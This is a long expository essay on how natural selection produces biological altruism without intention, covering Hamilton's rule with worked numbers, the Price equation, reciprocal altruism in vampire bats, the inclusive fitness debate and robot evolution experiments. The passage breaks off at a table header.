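# Altruism without intention: how natural selection produces helping behaviour, and how it differs from purpose

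## Altruism, intention and natural selection

Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers an organism's expected number of offspring and raises another's. It is common among animals, especially those with complex societies, and occurs even in species that nobody thinks of as kind. For example, when a worker pupa of the garden ant *Lasius neglectus* has a fatal fungal infection, it gives off a scent that prompts adult workers to pull it out of its cocoon, bite it and disinfect it, which kills it. Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues reported this in *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies* (2025), and journalists have described the scent as a "kill me" signal, as Lius did in *Sick, Immobile Young Ants Send “Kill Me” Signal to Colony Workers*.

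The pupae's scent may have evolved because of its effect on the workers, without any pupa choosing anything. Dawson and colleagues had this possibility in mind, and their evidence favours an evolved signal over a passive by-product of disease, but it has no bearing on whether pupae choose to send the signal. The phrase "Kill me" sounds like a request, which would normally come from somebody who wants something. One heading in The Brighter Side of News' *Dying for the nest* goes further and describes the signal as a proven choice. The passage beneath it presents the experiment as a test of whether the signal was intentional or a side effect of decay, which omits the possibility that it evolved without intention.

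To work out who, if anyone, intends the pupa to die, it helps to distinguish several terms that people conflate in ordinary speech.

### The terms

An organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can expect to leave, so luck does not affect it. If lightning strikes one of two identical trees, the two were still equally fit.

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when heritable differences affect how much organisms reproduce. Variants that leave more offspring tend to be more common in the next generation because their offspring tend to inherit the traits that differ, and nobody has to compare the variants or choose between them for this to happen.

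A selection pressure ("evolutionary pressure" in everyday speech) is a feature of the environment that makes some heritable variants reproduce more than others. The fungus is one for the ants. Dawson and colleagues cite figures of 5,000 spores in a gram of soil and up to 12 million from a single carcass, and the nest is full of closely packed relatives. No force pushes the ants towards a solution, although the word "pressure" suggests one. Some lineages coped with the fungus better than others and left more descendants as a result.

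An intention is an inner state that represents an outcome and guides behaviour towards it. Someone who walks to the kitchen for a glass of water has a state of mind that represents the water, and will try another door if the usual one is locked. A burr that hooks onto a dog's coat is carried to fresh ground where its seeds can grow, but nothing inside the burr represents that ground.

Biological altruism, as defined above, concerns effects on reproduction, regardless of motive. Psychological altruism is the motive of wanting another's good for their own sake. It does not depend on reproductive effects, so a failed attempt to help still counts, as does help that requires no sacrifice. Intending to help is not enough, however. A man who lends his neighbour a ladder only so that he can borrow the neighbour's drill intends to help, but he is not a psychological altruist.

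The biological definition of altruism depends on how an act affects reproduction, while the everyday definition depends on the intention behind it, so an act can meet either definition without meeting the other. The table classifies acts by whether helping reduces the helper's own reproduction and whether the helper intends to help.

| | No intention to help | Intention to help |
|---|---|---|
| **Helping lowers the helper's own fitness** | A sterile worker ant rears the queen's brood | A man dies rather than betray his comrades, and leaves no children |
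| **Helping does not lower the helper's own fitness** | An animal joins a herd for safety, which also makes the others safer | A mother nurses her sick child for the child's sake, and the child survives to be counted among her offspring |

*Biological Altruism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of the ant, the herd animal and the man who dies for his comrades, a case Charles Darwin discussed in *The Descent of Man* (1871). The mother is perhaps the most instructive of the four examples. Most people would readily call her devotion altruistic, but it is not altruistic in the biological sense, because her care increases the number of her offspring that survive.

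One complication with the biological definition is the period over which to count gains and losses in fitness. A vampire bat that regurgitates blood for a hungry companion loses a meal that night, but it may gain overall if the companion later returns the favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends counting over the whole lifetime, so that sharing blood is not biologically altruistic if the donor eventually regains at least as much fitness as it lost. This rule is difficult to apply because lifetime fitness is notoriously hard to estimate.

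The other complication is that the ant pupa gives up almost no direct reproduction by releasing its scent. Workers of this species produce no offspring, and a fatally infected one has no future in any case. Dawson and colleagues expect altruistic signalling of disease to evolve precisely where the signaller is closely related to its group and has little reproduction of its own to lose. The pupa is therefore a dramatic but not very clear example of biological altruism. The loss is easier to see if one compares a worker's whole way of life with that of an insect that breeds for itself.

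### Four candidates for the intention

When people say that the pupa's death is "meant" to protect the colony, they might be attributing the intention to a designer, to evolution, to the pupa's genes or to the pupa itself. These are separate claims, and some could be true while others are false.

A designer would be someone outside the process who arranged for ants to behave this way. The idea has a long history because organisms do look arranged. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the zoologist Mayr (1961) quotes the physiologist Claude Bernard as saying that the processes of life seemed to follow "some invisible guide". Mayr replied that naming the guide, as a vital force or anything else, merely replaces one unknown with another. An organism is well adapted because selection acted on its ancestors, and a plan by "Nature" or "God" has no part in the explanation. This is true of wild ants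 but not entirely of sheepdogs, because shepherds had their flocks in mind when they chose which dogs to breed.

Mayr also firmly denied that evolution itself could have a purpose. He argued that individuals can act purposefully but that historical processes, including natural selection, cannot. Natural selection consists of births and deaths over many generations, and nothing in that process could represent a healthy colony and guide events towards it.

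Writers have more often attributed purpose to genes, at least in their wording. Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976) made it common to describe genes as competitors scheming to multiply. In this description, the pupa dies as part of its genes' plan to save their copies in other ants. Dawkins called this a metaphor, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that genes do not literally "try" to do anything. Such language is still hard to avoid. Earlier in the same entry, a gene "wants to maximize" its copies, and Mayr wrote that selection "does its best" to favour useful behaviour in the same article where he denied that natural selection has a purpose.

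The metaphor of the selfish gene becomes misleading when it is applied to the animal. Neil Tsutsui, a behavioural ecologist at Berkeley who took no part in the ant study, said in WHQR's *Sick young ants send out a 'kill me' scent to prevent deadly* (2026) that the pupa's act is "kind of a selfish behavior", because it helps relatives to pass on the genes they share with the pupa. This is correct about gene copies but misleading about the ant, for two reasons that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. First, if selfishness means acting with one's own interests in view, a creature without intentions can be neither selfish nor kind. Second, any trait that spreads by natural selection does so because the genes behind it become more common. If that makes a trait selfish, no behaviour that evolves this way can be called altruistic.

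There is no general answer to whether the organism itself intends to help. Human beings plainly do intend to help one another at times. An ant pupa sealed in its cocoon presumably does not, but no firmer conclusion is possible without evidence about what happens inside the animal. Whether a monkey that gives an alarm call intends to help is open to investigation.

Mayr's vocabulary can confuse the issue because he called the behaviour of organisms in general "purposive", including a bird beginning its migration and an insect selecting a plant to live on. He meant that inherited instructions control the behaviour and that it tends towards a useful end, and he compared it with the operations of a programmed computer. Some of these programs leave more to experience than others. A young cowbird, raised in the nest of another species, seeks out other cowbirds although it has never seen one, whereas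 a newly hatched gosling will accept as its parent the first moving object it can follow. Purposiveness in this sense requires much less than intention, because a program can reliably produce a useful result without containing anything that represents that result. Mayr could therefore call the insect purposive without saying whether it intends anything.

### Two kinds of "why"

Mayr's article is better known for another distinction, which explains why "the pupa did it to save the colony" sounds like a statement about the pupa's mind. He asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August, and he listed four causes that he considered equally legitimate. The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter. It has inherited a constitution that makes it migrate in response to certain stimuli, unlike the screech owl that nests beside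 it and stays all year. The days had become short enough to make the bird ready to leave. A north wind had also brought cold air that day.

Mayr called the shortening days and the cold air proximate causes, which explain how the bird's body, interacting with its surroundings, produced the behaviour at that moment. The winter famine and the inherited constitution are ultimate causes, which explain why the species came to have a body that works this way. "Ultimate" here means further back in history, not deeper or more real.

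The two kinds of answer are compatible because they address different questions. A physiologist could trace every step from day length to wingbeat and still not know why warblers have this machinery and screech owls lack it. Knowing only that migrants had outbred stay-at-homes would not explain why this bird left on the 25th rather than the 20th. Biologists have nevertheless argued as if one answer could refute the other. Mayr's example is a passage by the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb objected that a tadpole far too young to live on land will grow legs if it eats thyroid gland. Both statements are true. The thyroid experiment identifies what triggers the growth but does not explain why frogs have a developmental system that grows legs.

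Two years after Mayr, the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen divided the field more finely. Tinbergen (1963), in *On aims and methods of ethology*, was trying to say what united the young science of animal behaviour, whose practitioners differed widely about what they were doing. He took over three questions from Julian Huxley, about causation, survival value and evolution, and added a fourth about development. Applied to the warbler, they come out roughly as follows:

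- Causation: what sets off the flight, inside the bird and around it?
- Development: how does a nestling grow into a bird that responds in this way?
- Survival value: what does a warbler gain by leaving?
- Evolution: from what earlier habits did migration arise, and by what steps?

Of Tinbergen's four levels, causation and development are proximate in Mayr's sense, while survival value and evolutionary history are ultimate. Students of behaviour have followed the scheme ever since, perhaps more rigidly than Tinbergen wished. Taborsky (2014) points out that Tinbergen offered it as a practical classification rather than a logical one, and argues that the four levels are not really separate.

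An intention, if the animal has one, is a proximate cause, part of what happens in the animal when it acts. Protection of the colony is an ultimate cause of the ant pupa's scent, because in the past pupae that produced the scent saved relatives who carried the same hereditary tendency. The phrase "to save the colony" can describe either kind of cause, so a reader may mistake the evolutionary statement for a psychological one and attribute to the pupa a motive that the evidence does not address.

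*Cause and Effect in Biology Revisited* (Laland, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011) accepts that Mayr's division prevents some pointless quarrels, but argues that bird migration was a conveniently easy case, because winter comes whether or not warblers migrate. The peacock's tail is harder, because it evolved through the preferences of peahens, which were evolving too. How a peahen chooses a mate is a proximate matter, yet such choices, added up over generations, are the selection pressure on the tail. The paper finds the same feedback in human cooperation, where some researchers treat teaching, imitation and punishment as mere mechanisms, while others hold that these practices change which kinds of behaviour selection favours.

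The objection is right that mechanisms can affect evolution, but why a trait evolved and what causes an individual's behaviour are still separate questions. A living peahen's preference helps to explain which male she mates with this spring, while the preferences of earlier generations of peahens help to explain why peacocks have long tails. Similarly, evidence that selection favoured a kind of altruistic help is not by itself evidence about what motivates the helper.

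### Why helping should disappear

Even with motive set aside, altruism is hard to explain in evolutionary terms. A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call when it sees a predator draws attention to itself. A monkey that kept quiet would avoid that danger and still benefit from the calls of others. Other things being equal, the silent monkeys should leave more offspring, and over time calling should disappear.

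A small model in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the argument exact. Organisms meet in pairs, and each is either altruistic or selfish. Two altruists end up with a fitness of 11 each, and two selfish organisms with 5 each. In a mixed pair the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist gets nothing. Offspring are of the same type as their single parent. Suppose that pairs form at random and that a fraction *p* of the population is altruistic. Then the average fitness of each type is

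altruist: 11*p*

selfish: 20*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 15*p*

The selfish type's average fitness is higher by 5 + 4*p*, which is positive whatever the value of *p*. If altruists start as half the population, they average 5.5 against 12.5 for the selfish type, and their share drops to about 31 per cent in the next generation, then to 13 and then to 3. The population's average fitness falls from 9 towards 5, although a population made up only of altruists would average 11.

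Sterile insects are the hardest case to explain, since a worker that leaves no offspring cannot pass on its helpfulness. This troubled Darwin, who answered in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that the workers' fertile relatives carry the same hereditary tendencies, so a family that produces useful sterile workers may leave more fertile descendants than one that does not. The model above excludes that possibility when it pairs organisms at random. William Hamilton made Darwin's argument explicit in 1964 with a rule under which helping can spread if the recipient's reproductive gain, multiplied by its relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's reproductive loss.

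## How natural selection can favour help that costs the helper

In the model of paired organisms above, altruists die out because pairs form at random, so a selfish organism is as likely as an altruist to have an altruistic partner. If altruists meet one another more often than they would by chance, the outcome can reverse. Hamilton's rule gives the exact condition for this, and we can derive it from a small example with new numbers.

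### Hamilton's rule in numbers

Suppose every animal in a population would leave 2 offspring without help. Each animal has one partner in its life. A helper leaves 1 fewer offspring because it helps, and its partner leaves 3 more, whether or not the partner is also a helper. Half the population are helpers at the start, and offspring are the same type as their parent.

If pairs form at random, half of all partners are helpers, so everyone gains an average of 1.5 offspring from a partner's help. Helpers then average 2 − 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 offspring and non-helpers 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. Helpers fall from 50 to about 42 per cent of the population in one generation and keep declining.

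Now suppose that partners are relatives, with a relatedness of one half, the figure for full siblings. Half the time, the partner has inherited the same gene variant from the same recent ancestor and is therefore of the same type. The other half of the time, the partner might as well be a random member of the population. A helper's chance of having a helper as its partner is now ½ + ½ × ½, or 75 per cent. A non-helper's chance is ½ × ½, or 25 per cent. The averages become

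helper: 2 − 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25

non-helper: 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.75

Helpers now rise from 50 to about 54 per cent. If partners remain related to the same degree, helpers reach 58 and then 62 per cent in the next two generations, and pass 80 per cent after nine generations.

The gap between the two averages, 0.5, comes from two differences between the types. Helpers pay the cost *c*, which is 1. They also have a helping partner more often, by 75 − 25 = 50 percentage points, and each such partner is worth the benefit *b*, which is 3. The gap is therefore 0.5 × 3 − 1, or *rb* − *c*. The starting proportion of helpers makes no difference to it. If that proportion is *p*, a helper's partner helps with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p* and a non-helper's with probability (1 − *r*)*p*, and the difference is always *r*. Helping spreads whenever

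*rb* > *c*

which is Hamilton's rule. With these costs and benefits, relatedness has to exceed one third, so help between full siblings spreads and help between half-siblings (*r* = ¼) does not.

Helpers leave more offspring on average than non-helpers, but they are still altruists because a helper that held back, with everything else unchanged, would leave an average of 4.25 offspring instead of 3.25. Helpers do better than non-helpers because the help tends to go to other helpers. The population averages 3 offspring whether pairs are random or related, because the same number of animals help in both cases.

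The derivation uses births, inheritance and the make-up of pairs, and does not depend on any animal's wishes or calculations. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had already recognised this in 1955, when he sketched the same idea. He imagined a rare gene that makes its carrier jump into a flooded river to save a child, at a one in ten risk of drowning. If the child is the carrier's own child or sibling, it has an even chance of carrying the gene too, so rescues save five copies of the gene for every one lost by drowning. Haldane added that he had no time to make such calculations when he pulled people out of the water himself.

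### Counting the same offspring from two sides

The example credited each animal with the help it received. Foster (2008) notes in *Altruism* that Hamilton's original papers also began this way, before Hamilton switched to crediting each animal with the help it gives. The resulting measure is called inclusive fitness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, quote Hamilton's instructions for calculating it, which are to remove the effects of an animal's social surroundings and then add the animal's effects on its neighbours, each multiplied by relatedness. In the example, a helper's inclusive fitness is 2 − 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 and a non-helper's is 2, so the gap is again 0.5.

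Counting the help an animal gives is practical because it focuses on what the animal's own behaviour changes. A biologist can ask which of several behaviours would yield the highest inclusive fitness, then look for that behaviour in nature. Selection tends to produce animals that behave as if they were maximising inclusive fitness, although they need not represent it.

However, it is a mistake to credit an animal with both the help it receives and the help it gives. In the example, this would make the helpers' advantage −1 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 2 instead of 0.5. The error can reverse the prediction. If helping cost 2 offspring instead of 1, helpers would do worse than non-helpers by 0.5 and decline, but double counting would put their advantage at 1. Wild and West show that, for full siblings, double counting leads to the conclusion that altruism spreads whenever *b* exceeds *c*, as if relatedness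 did not matter.

### The Price equation and selection between groups

In 1970 George Price published an equation that covers this example and any other change in a population between one generation and the next. Give every animal a score *p*, which is 1 for a helper and 0 for a non-helper, so that the average score *p̄* is the proportion of helpers. Let *w* be the number of offspring an animal leaves, with average *w̄*. Then

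*w̄* Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w* Δ*p*)

The average number of offspring multiplied by the change in the proportion of helpers equals the covariance between number of offspring and being a helper, plus a correction for offspring that differ from their parents. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so it is positive if helpers tend to leave more offspring than non-helpers. The correction is zero here because offspring always match their parents.

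*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) shows that, for help of this simple kind, the covariance equals (*rb* − *c*)Var(*p*). The variance measures how mixed the population is, and equals 0.25 when half the animals are helpers. Here *rb* − *c* is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Dividing by the average of 3 offspring gives 0.042, which is the rise in the share of helpers from 50 to 54 per cent.

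If the population consists of groups, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(*w*, *p*) = covariance between groups + average covariance within groups

The between-group part compares group averages and is positive if groups with more helpers leave more offspring per member. The within-group part compares animals with their own groupmates. The split is easy to calculate in the example because each pair is a group of two.

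| Pair | Offspring of each | Average | Share of pairs if random | Share of pairs if *r* = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two helpers | 4 and 4 | 4 | 25% | 37.5% |
| One of each | helper 1, non-helper 5 | 3 | 50% | 25% |
| Two non-helpers | 2 and 2 | 2 | 25% | 37.5% |

When partners are paired at random, selection between groups contributes +0.25 and selection within groups −0.5, so helpers become less common. When partners are related, the contributions are +0.375 and −0.25, which add up to 0.125, as before. Relatedness doesn't change how badly a helper does in a mixed pair, but it makes mixed pairs rarer and makes pairs differ more from one another.

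For this reason many theorists, including Foster, regard kin selection and group selection as two accounts of one process. Kin selection explains altruism by the benefits to relatives, and group selection by the success of groups that contain more altruists. Foster observes that sterile workers can be explained by the benefits to their relatives or to the colony, but that both explanations require relatedness. In Foster's account, group selection acquired a bad name when V. C. Wynne-Edwards applied it uncritically to large groups of unrelated animals. This was a version of "good of the species" reasoning (see "How natural selection differs from planning").

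Not everyone accepts that group selection and inclusive fitness are equivalent. In 2014 van Veelen and two colleagues published a model of group selection that, they argued, cannot be analysed using inclusive fitness, and in 2020 van Veelen called the claim of equivalence "not true and not relevant". Other critics are less concerned with the mathematics than with which description shows the causes best, a question that agreement on the mathematics does not settle. The biologist David Sloan Wilson and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that groups can have a functional organisation much as organisms do, so biologists should recognise competition between groups as selection in its own right.

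Some of the disagreement is also about the word "altruism". Theorists of group selection have often applied it to any cooperative act that lowers an animal's share of reproduction within its group. Imagine a prairie dog, one of ten unrelated animals in a burrow, whose digging costs it 1 offspring and gives the group 20 more, 2 for each member. The digger gains 1 overall while its neighbours gain 2, so its share falls although its own reproduction rises. Foster calls this weak altruism. It is not biological altruism as defined here, and needs no relatedness to evolve. In a group of *n* animals that share a benefit *b* equally, the general condition is

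(*b*/*n*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] > *c*

where the 1 stands for the digger's own share. For sterile workers, which have no reproduction of their own to increase, only the part of the benefit that goes to relatives can make up for the cost.

### How help finds relatives

Hamilton's rule requires help to reach relatives more often than it would by chance, but the helper need not know who its relatives are. This happens most simply when young animals settle near their birthplace. Their neighbours will then tend to be relatives, so an animal that helps whoever is nearby will mostly help kin. Hamilton noted in 1964 that an animal could benefit just by being more generous close to home than far away.

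Animals that stay near home also compete with their relatives for food and space. An animal that helps its sister to raise more young may leave less room for its brother's. Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that, in a simple model, the benefit of helping relatives and the harm from this competition cancel exactly, so limited movement alone does not favour altruism. In later models altruism can still be favoured, for example if local groups grow when their members help one another, so that the extra young do not merely displace relatives.

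When relatives compete with each other, leaving home can be a form of help. Wild and West describe a model in which each offspring either stays in its parents' group or sets off for another, with a probability μ of dying on the way. Leaving frees up places for the relatives that stay. When almost nobody leaves, selection favours leaving if relatedness within the group exceeds μ, which is Hamilton's rule with μ as the cost and a benefit of 1. To calculate the effect, Wild and West imagine an offspring that was going to stay but changes its mind. They add that the "anthropomorphic language here is merely a device". The model requires only some heritable variation in how often offspring leave.

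Animals can also direct their help by a cue that usually goes with kinship, such as a smell learned in the nest. Suppose half of an animal's neighbours are full siblings and half are unrelated, so average relatedness is one quarter. With the costs and benefits of the earlier example, helping every neighbour gives *rb* = 0.75, which is less than the cost of 1, and the behaviour declines. Helping only those that smell of the home nest gives *rb* = 1.5, and the behaviour spreads. This kind of rule can misfire when the cue doesn't match kinship. Reed warblers feed the cuckoo chick in their nest because in the past the chicks in a warbler's nest were usually its own. Researchers can also create such mismatches deliberately, as they have with fostered rats ("How researchers test whether an animal means to help").

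Strictly speaking, relatedness in Hamilton's rule refers to sharing the gene variant behind the help, not to family ties. Hamilton saw that a single gene might give its carriers a visible mark and also make them help anyone else with the mark. Dawkins later illustrated this with an imaginary green beard. Such a gene could spread among animals that are not kin, but a helper's sacrifice would not help copies of its other genes spread. Selection would therefore favour variants of those other genes that suppressed the help. Help between relatives avoids this conflict because common descent makes them more alike across the whole genome.

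### Returned favours

Help can spread between unrelated animals if those that receive it later return it. Robert Trivers set out this idea in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971), and ten years later the political scientist Robert Axelrod and Hamilton put it in mathematical form. In a simplified version of their model, two animals meet, and each can help the other at a cost *c* to itself and a benefit *b* to its partner. After each meeting, they meet again with probability *q*. An animal that plays "tit for tat" helps at the first meeting, then does whatever its partner did at the previous one.

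Two animals that play tit for tat help each other at every meeting. Each gains *b* − *c* every time, and they meet 1/(1 − *q*) times on average. An animal that never helps gains *b* from a tit-for-tat partner at their first meeting and nothing afterwards. Tit for tat therefore resists constant defection if

(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *q*) > *b*

which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*. If helping costs 1 and is worth 3, the chance of meeting again must exceed one third. At a chance of one half, for example, an animal that plays tit for tat gains 4 in total with a partner of its own kind, while a defector gains only 3. The condition can also be written as *qb* > *c*, which is Hamilton's rule with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

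The same inequality does not explain how tit for tat could first become common. A lone animal that plays it among defectors bears the cost of helping at every first meeting and gets nothing back. Axelrod and Hamilton suggested that it could start in a cluster of animals, perhaps relatives, that met one another more often than they would by chance. If the chance of meeting again is 0.9 and the costs and benefits are as before, tit for tat can spread even if only about 5 per cent of its players' partners also play it.

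The model does not assume that animals expect a return, although reciprocal altruism is often defined as helping "with the expectation" of one. The chance that two animals will meet again depends on how they live, and they need not know it. Tit for tat requires only some trace of what the partner did last time. Axelrod and Hamilton thought that even bacteria could follow strategies of this sort, since responding to a neighbour's behaviour does not take a brain. Some animals may well expect favours in return, but that would need separate evidence.

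When a helper gets back more than it gave, Foster classes the help as behaviour that raises the helper's own reproduction, not as biological altruism. He considers such help extremely important in human cooperation but rare in other species, because it usually requires an animal to recognise individuals and remember what they did.

The best-known candidate is blood-sharing in vampire bats, which die after about 70 hours without a meal. Foster objected in 2008 that benefits to kin and to the group were also at work in these bats. Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, tried to separate the explanations in a captive colony of mixed relatedness. Over two years they withheld food from 20 bats, one at a time, and recorded which companions fed them. The amount of food a bat had received from another was 8.5 times more important than relatedness in predicting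 how much it gave that bat, and 64 per cent of the pairs that shared food were unrelated. Donors also started the sharing more often than recipients did, so the hungry bats probably had not harassed them into it.

Carter and colleagues (2020) then brought together unfamiliar bats from distant roosts and watched new relationships form. The bats first groomed each other, which requires little of the groomer, and some later shared blood. These results make it hard to attribute the sharing to kinship alone, but they do not establish that the bats play tit for tat. That would require evidence that a bat stops feeding a partner that stops giving, and a correlation between food given and food received is weaker evidence.

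### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Few biologists doubt that altruism can evolve, but they have disagreed bitterly about whether inclusive fitness is the right way to explain it. The best-known attack on inclusive fitness is *The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010). Eusociality is the way of life of ants, termites and some bees and wasps, in which some colony members give up part or all of their own reproduction to raise others' young. The paper drew particular attention because the entomologist E. O. Wilson had once been a leading supporter of Hamilton's theory, as Woodford (2019) recalls in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*.

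Nowak and colleagues criticised an explanation that had helped make inclusive fitness theory popular. In ants, bees and wasps, females develop from fertilised eggs and males from unfertilised ones, so full sisters are related by three quarters, while a mother and daughter are related by only one half. A female might therefore do better to raise sisters than daughters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism* still uses this to help explain sterile workers. But termites, some shrimps and mole rats are eusocial without this system of inheritance, and none of the roughly 70,000 known species of parasitoid wasps and their near relatives is eusocial, although they have it. The argument also leaves out brothers. A worker is related to them by only one quarter, so raising equal numbers of brothers and sisters gains it no more than raising its own offspring would.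 Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that specialists had already abandoned the explanation and that its failure did not refute inclusive fitness theory.

Their more general, mathematical objection was that inclusive fitness gives exact answers only if differences in fitness are small, the effects of behaviour simply add up, and animals interact in pairs within certain special kinds of population. Ordinary models of natural selection, which follow gene variants directly, need none of these restrictions and give the same answer wherever inclusive fitness works. Many models do yield a condition of the form "something > *c*/*b*", but the "something" is often not relatedness, which is why they claimed that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds".

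In place of the theory, Nowak and colleagues proposed that eusociality evolved in stages. Groups form, often as families. Some species already have traits that suit them to colony life, above all a nest worth defending. A mutation then keeps grown daughters at home, and competition between colonies shapes later evolution. Even solitary bees have some of these traits. When experimenters force females of certain solitary species to share a nest, the bees divide up the foraging, digging and guarding, apparently because each bee moves on from a job that another is already doing.

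One model follows a gene variant that makes some daughters stay and work. The variant can invade a solitary population only if even a few workers greatly increase the queen's egg-laying or her chances of survival. Once the variant is common, it is much easier to maintain. In this account, the advantage of a defensible nest causes eusociality, and close kinship within colonies results from daughters staying at home.

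Many replies followed, and 137 biologists signed one of them. The most direct, *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (Liao, Rong and Queller, 2015), re-examined the same kind of model. The original model had assumed high relatedness throughout, so it could not show what would happen if relatedness were lower. When Liao and colleagues let relatedness vary, it affected whether workers evolved. This is a strong answer to the claim that relatedness is only a consequence, since we ordinarily call a factor a cause if varying it changes the outcome.

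Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, replied that Liao and colleagues had distorted the original argument, modelled situations irrelevant to how eusociality evolved, and not used inclusive fitness to analyse their own models. In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (2015), Queller, Rong and Liao partly agreed with this response. They took Nowak and Allen to be saying that relatedness does matter, but that other factors decide which species become eusocial when relatedness is high and constant. They answered that this already follows from Hamilton's rule, because if *r* is the same everywhere, only *b* and *c* can explain why some species become eusocial and others don't. The emphasis on nests is therefore compatible with kin selection, since a good nest raises the benefit of staying to help, and relatedness affects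 how large that benefit has to be.

The evidence from living animals was also in dispute. Nowak and colleagues objected that researchers usually measured relatedness and looked for correlations with behaviour, when a proper test would measure every quantity in the inclusive-fitness calculation. Foster reproduces one such correlation, which covers nine species of wasp and the honeybee. In colonies that have lost their queen, fewer workers lay eggs in species whose workers are more closely related, as expected under kin selection. In colonies with a queen, the trend is reversed, because workers in species with low relatedness tend to destroy one another's eggs, so a worker gains little by laying. Relatedness affects the workers' restraint in two ways, and a simple correlation between kinship and altruism could easily miss one of them.

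A study of red squirrels in the Yukon came closer to the test that Nowak and colleagues wanted. Jamieson Gorrell and colleagues (2010) estimated the cost of adopting an orphan from the drop in a litter's survival when it gains one more pup, and the benefit from the orphan's better chance of survival. Females adopted orphans when *rb* exceeded *c* and did not when it fell short, but this finding rests on only five adoptions. Partly because relatedness, benefit and cost are hard to measure together in the wild, researchers have also tested the rule in robots, for which they can set the costs and benefits.

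Van Veelen's paper of 2025 offers a way out of the mathematical quarrel. The version of Hamilton's rule derived above assumes that an act of help is worth the same whatever the partner does. Suppose instead that helping costs 1 and gives the partner 1, but that when both partners help, each gains a further 0.8. If the benefit of mutual help is *d*, the condition for helping to spread becomes

*rb* + [*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*]*d* > *c*

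With a relatedness of one half, this holds only if *p* is greater than a quarter, so helping spreads if more than a quarter of the population already help and declines if fewer do. No fixed values of *b* and *c* in the original rule could produce that result.

Defenders of the original rule can still make it fit by defining *b* and *c* as statistical averages, which then change with the proportion of helpers. The rule then always gives the right direction of change, but Van Veelen objects that even a rule that leaves out the partner altogether can do the same. He proposes choosing the version whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes. Researchers should therefore study how fitness depends on behaviour in their species rather than ask whether Hamilton's rule holds. On this approach, Nowak and colleagues are right that the simple rule is often inadequate, but relatedness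 is kept because it also appears in the more general rules.

Lutz Fromhage, Michael Jennions and colleagues have argued since 2019 that Hamilton's definition of inclusive fitness excludes too much. A termite queen cannot reproduce without workers, so if every effect of her social surroundings is removed, she seems to have no fitness of her own. They propose a "folk" version that counts all of an animal's own offspring as well as its effects on relatives. Wild and West answered in November 2026 that Hamilton's definition removes only the effects of differences between an animal's surroundings and the population average. If a queen that can produce *f* offspring changed places with a worker, she would lose *f* and gain only *rf*, so the theory correctly implies that being the queen is better. The folk version, they argue, counts some offspring twice and then needs a correction that leads back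 to inclusive fitness. The queen example supports Wild and West, although both have long used the theory and the other side may yet reply.

Inclusive fitness therefore remains in wide use, and biologists still argue mainly about how general it is and how best to define it. None of the disputed points depends on what an insect wants. Nowak and colleagues write that the traits which prepared some species for colony life arose "with no anticipation" of that role. They also deny that workers are "independent agents", while Liao and colleagues insist that workers are agents whose interests can conflict with the queen's. This disagreement is also about genes. In Liao and colleagues' sense, workers are agents if selection can favour variants that make them lay their own eggs against the queen's reproductive interest, whether or not the workers have aims.

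## Robots that evolved to help without being able to intend it

Researchers cannot easily establish whether an ant has aims, because they cannot read everything that goes on inside it. Robots are easier to examine. In evolutionary robotics, a robot's genome is a string of numbers that sets the connection strengths in a small artificial neural network, which turns sensor readings into movements. The numbers are random at first, so the first robots drive about aimlessly. Robots that score well on a task pass on more copies of their genomes, with random mutations, and effective behaviour usually appears within a few hundred generations. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) traces the idea to Alan Turing in the 1950s and the first experiments with robots to the early 1990s.

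Such robots allow a cleaner test of altruism than animals do. The experimenter sets how closely the robots are related and how much fitness the helper loses and the recipient gains, and can inspect every part of the helper for anything that might represent another robot's welfare. If altruism evolves in robots with no such representation, its evolution does not require intention.

In an early version from 2009, ten robots the size of sugar cubes shared an arena with small tokens that one robot could push and large tokens that took at least two. A robot earned a point for pushing a small token to a white wall, while a large token pushed there earned a point for every robot in the group. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which brought them the same reward for less effort. Groups of clones (robots with identical genomes) mostly pushed the large ones.

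### A test of Hamilton's rule

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, went further and checked whether altruism appeared at the exact point where the rule predicts it. They simulated groups of eight robots, each of which had a minute at a time to push food items to the white wall of a half-metre arena. A robot's network had six sensory neurons, three intermediate ones and three outputs, and 33 genes set its 33 connection weights. (The paper's discussion mentions 33 neurons, but that is the number of connections.)

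Two of the outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined who got the points for an item the robot delivered. If the robot kept the item, it received *c* points. If it shared the item, it received nothing and the other seven robots split *b* points equally.

Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. A robot's chance of passing on its genome was proportional to its own points. Waibel and colleagues set relatedness by filling the groups with different mixtures of clones. Any two robots in a group were either clones or unrelated, so average relatedness was the proportion of the 28 possible pairs that were clones.

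| Make-up of each group | Identical pairs | Relatedness |
|---|---|---|
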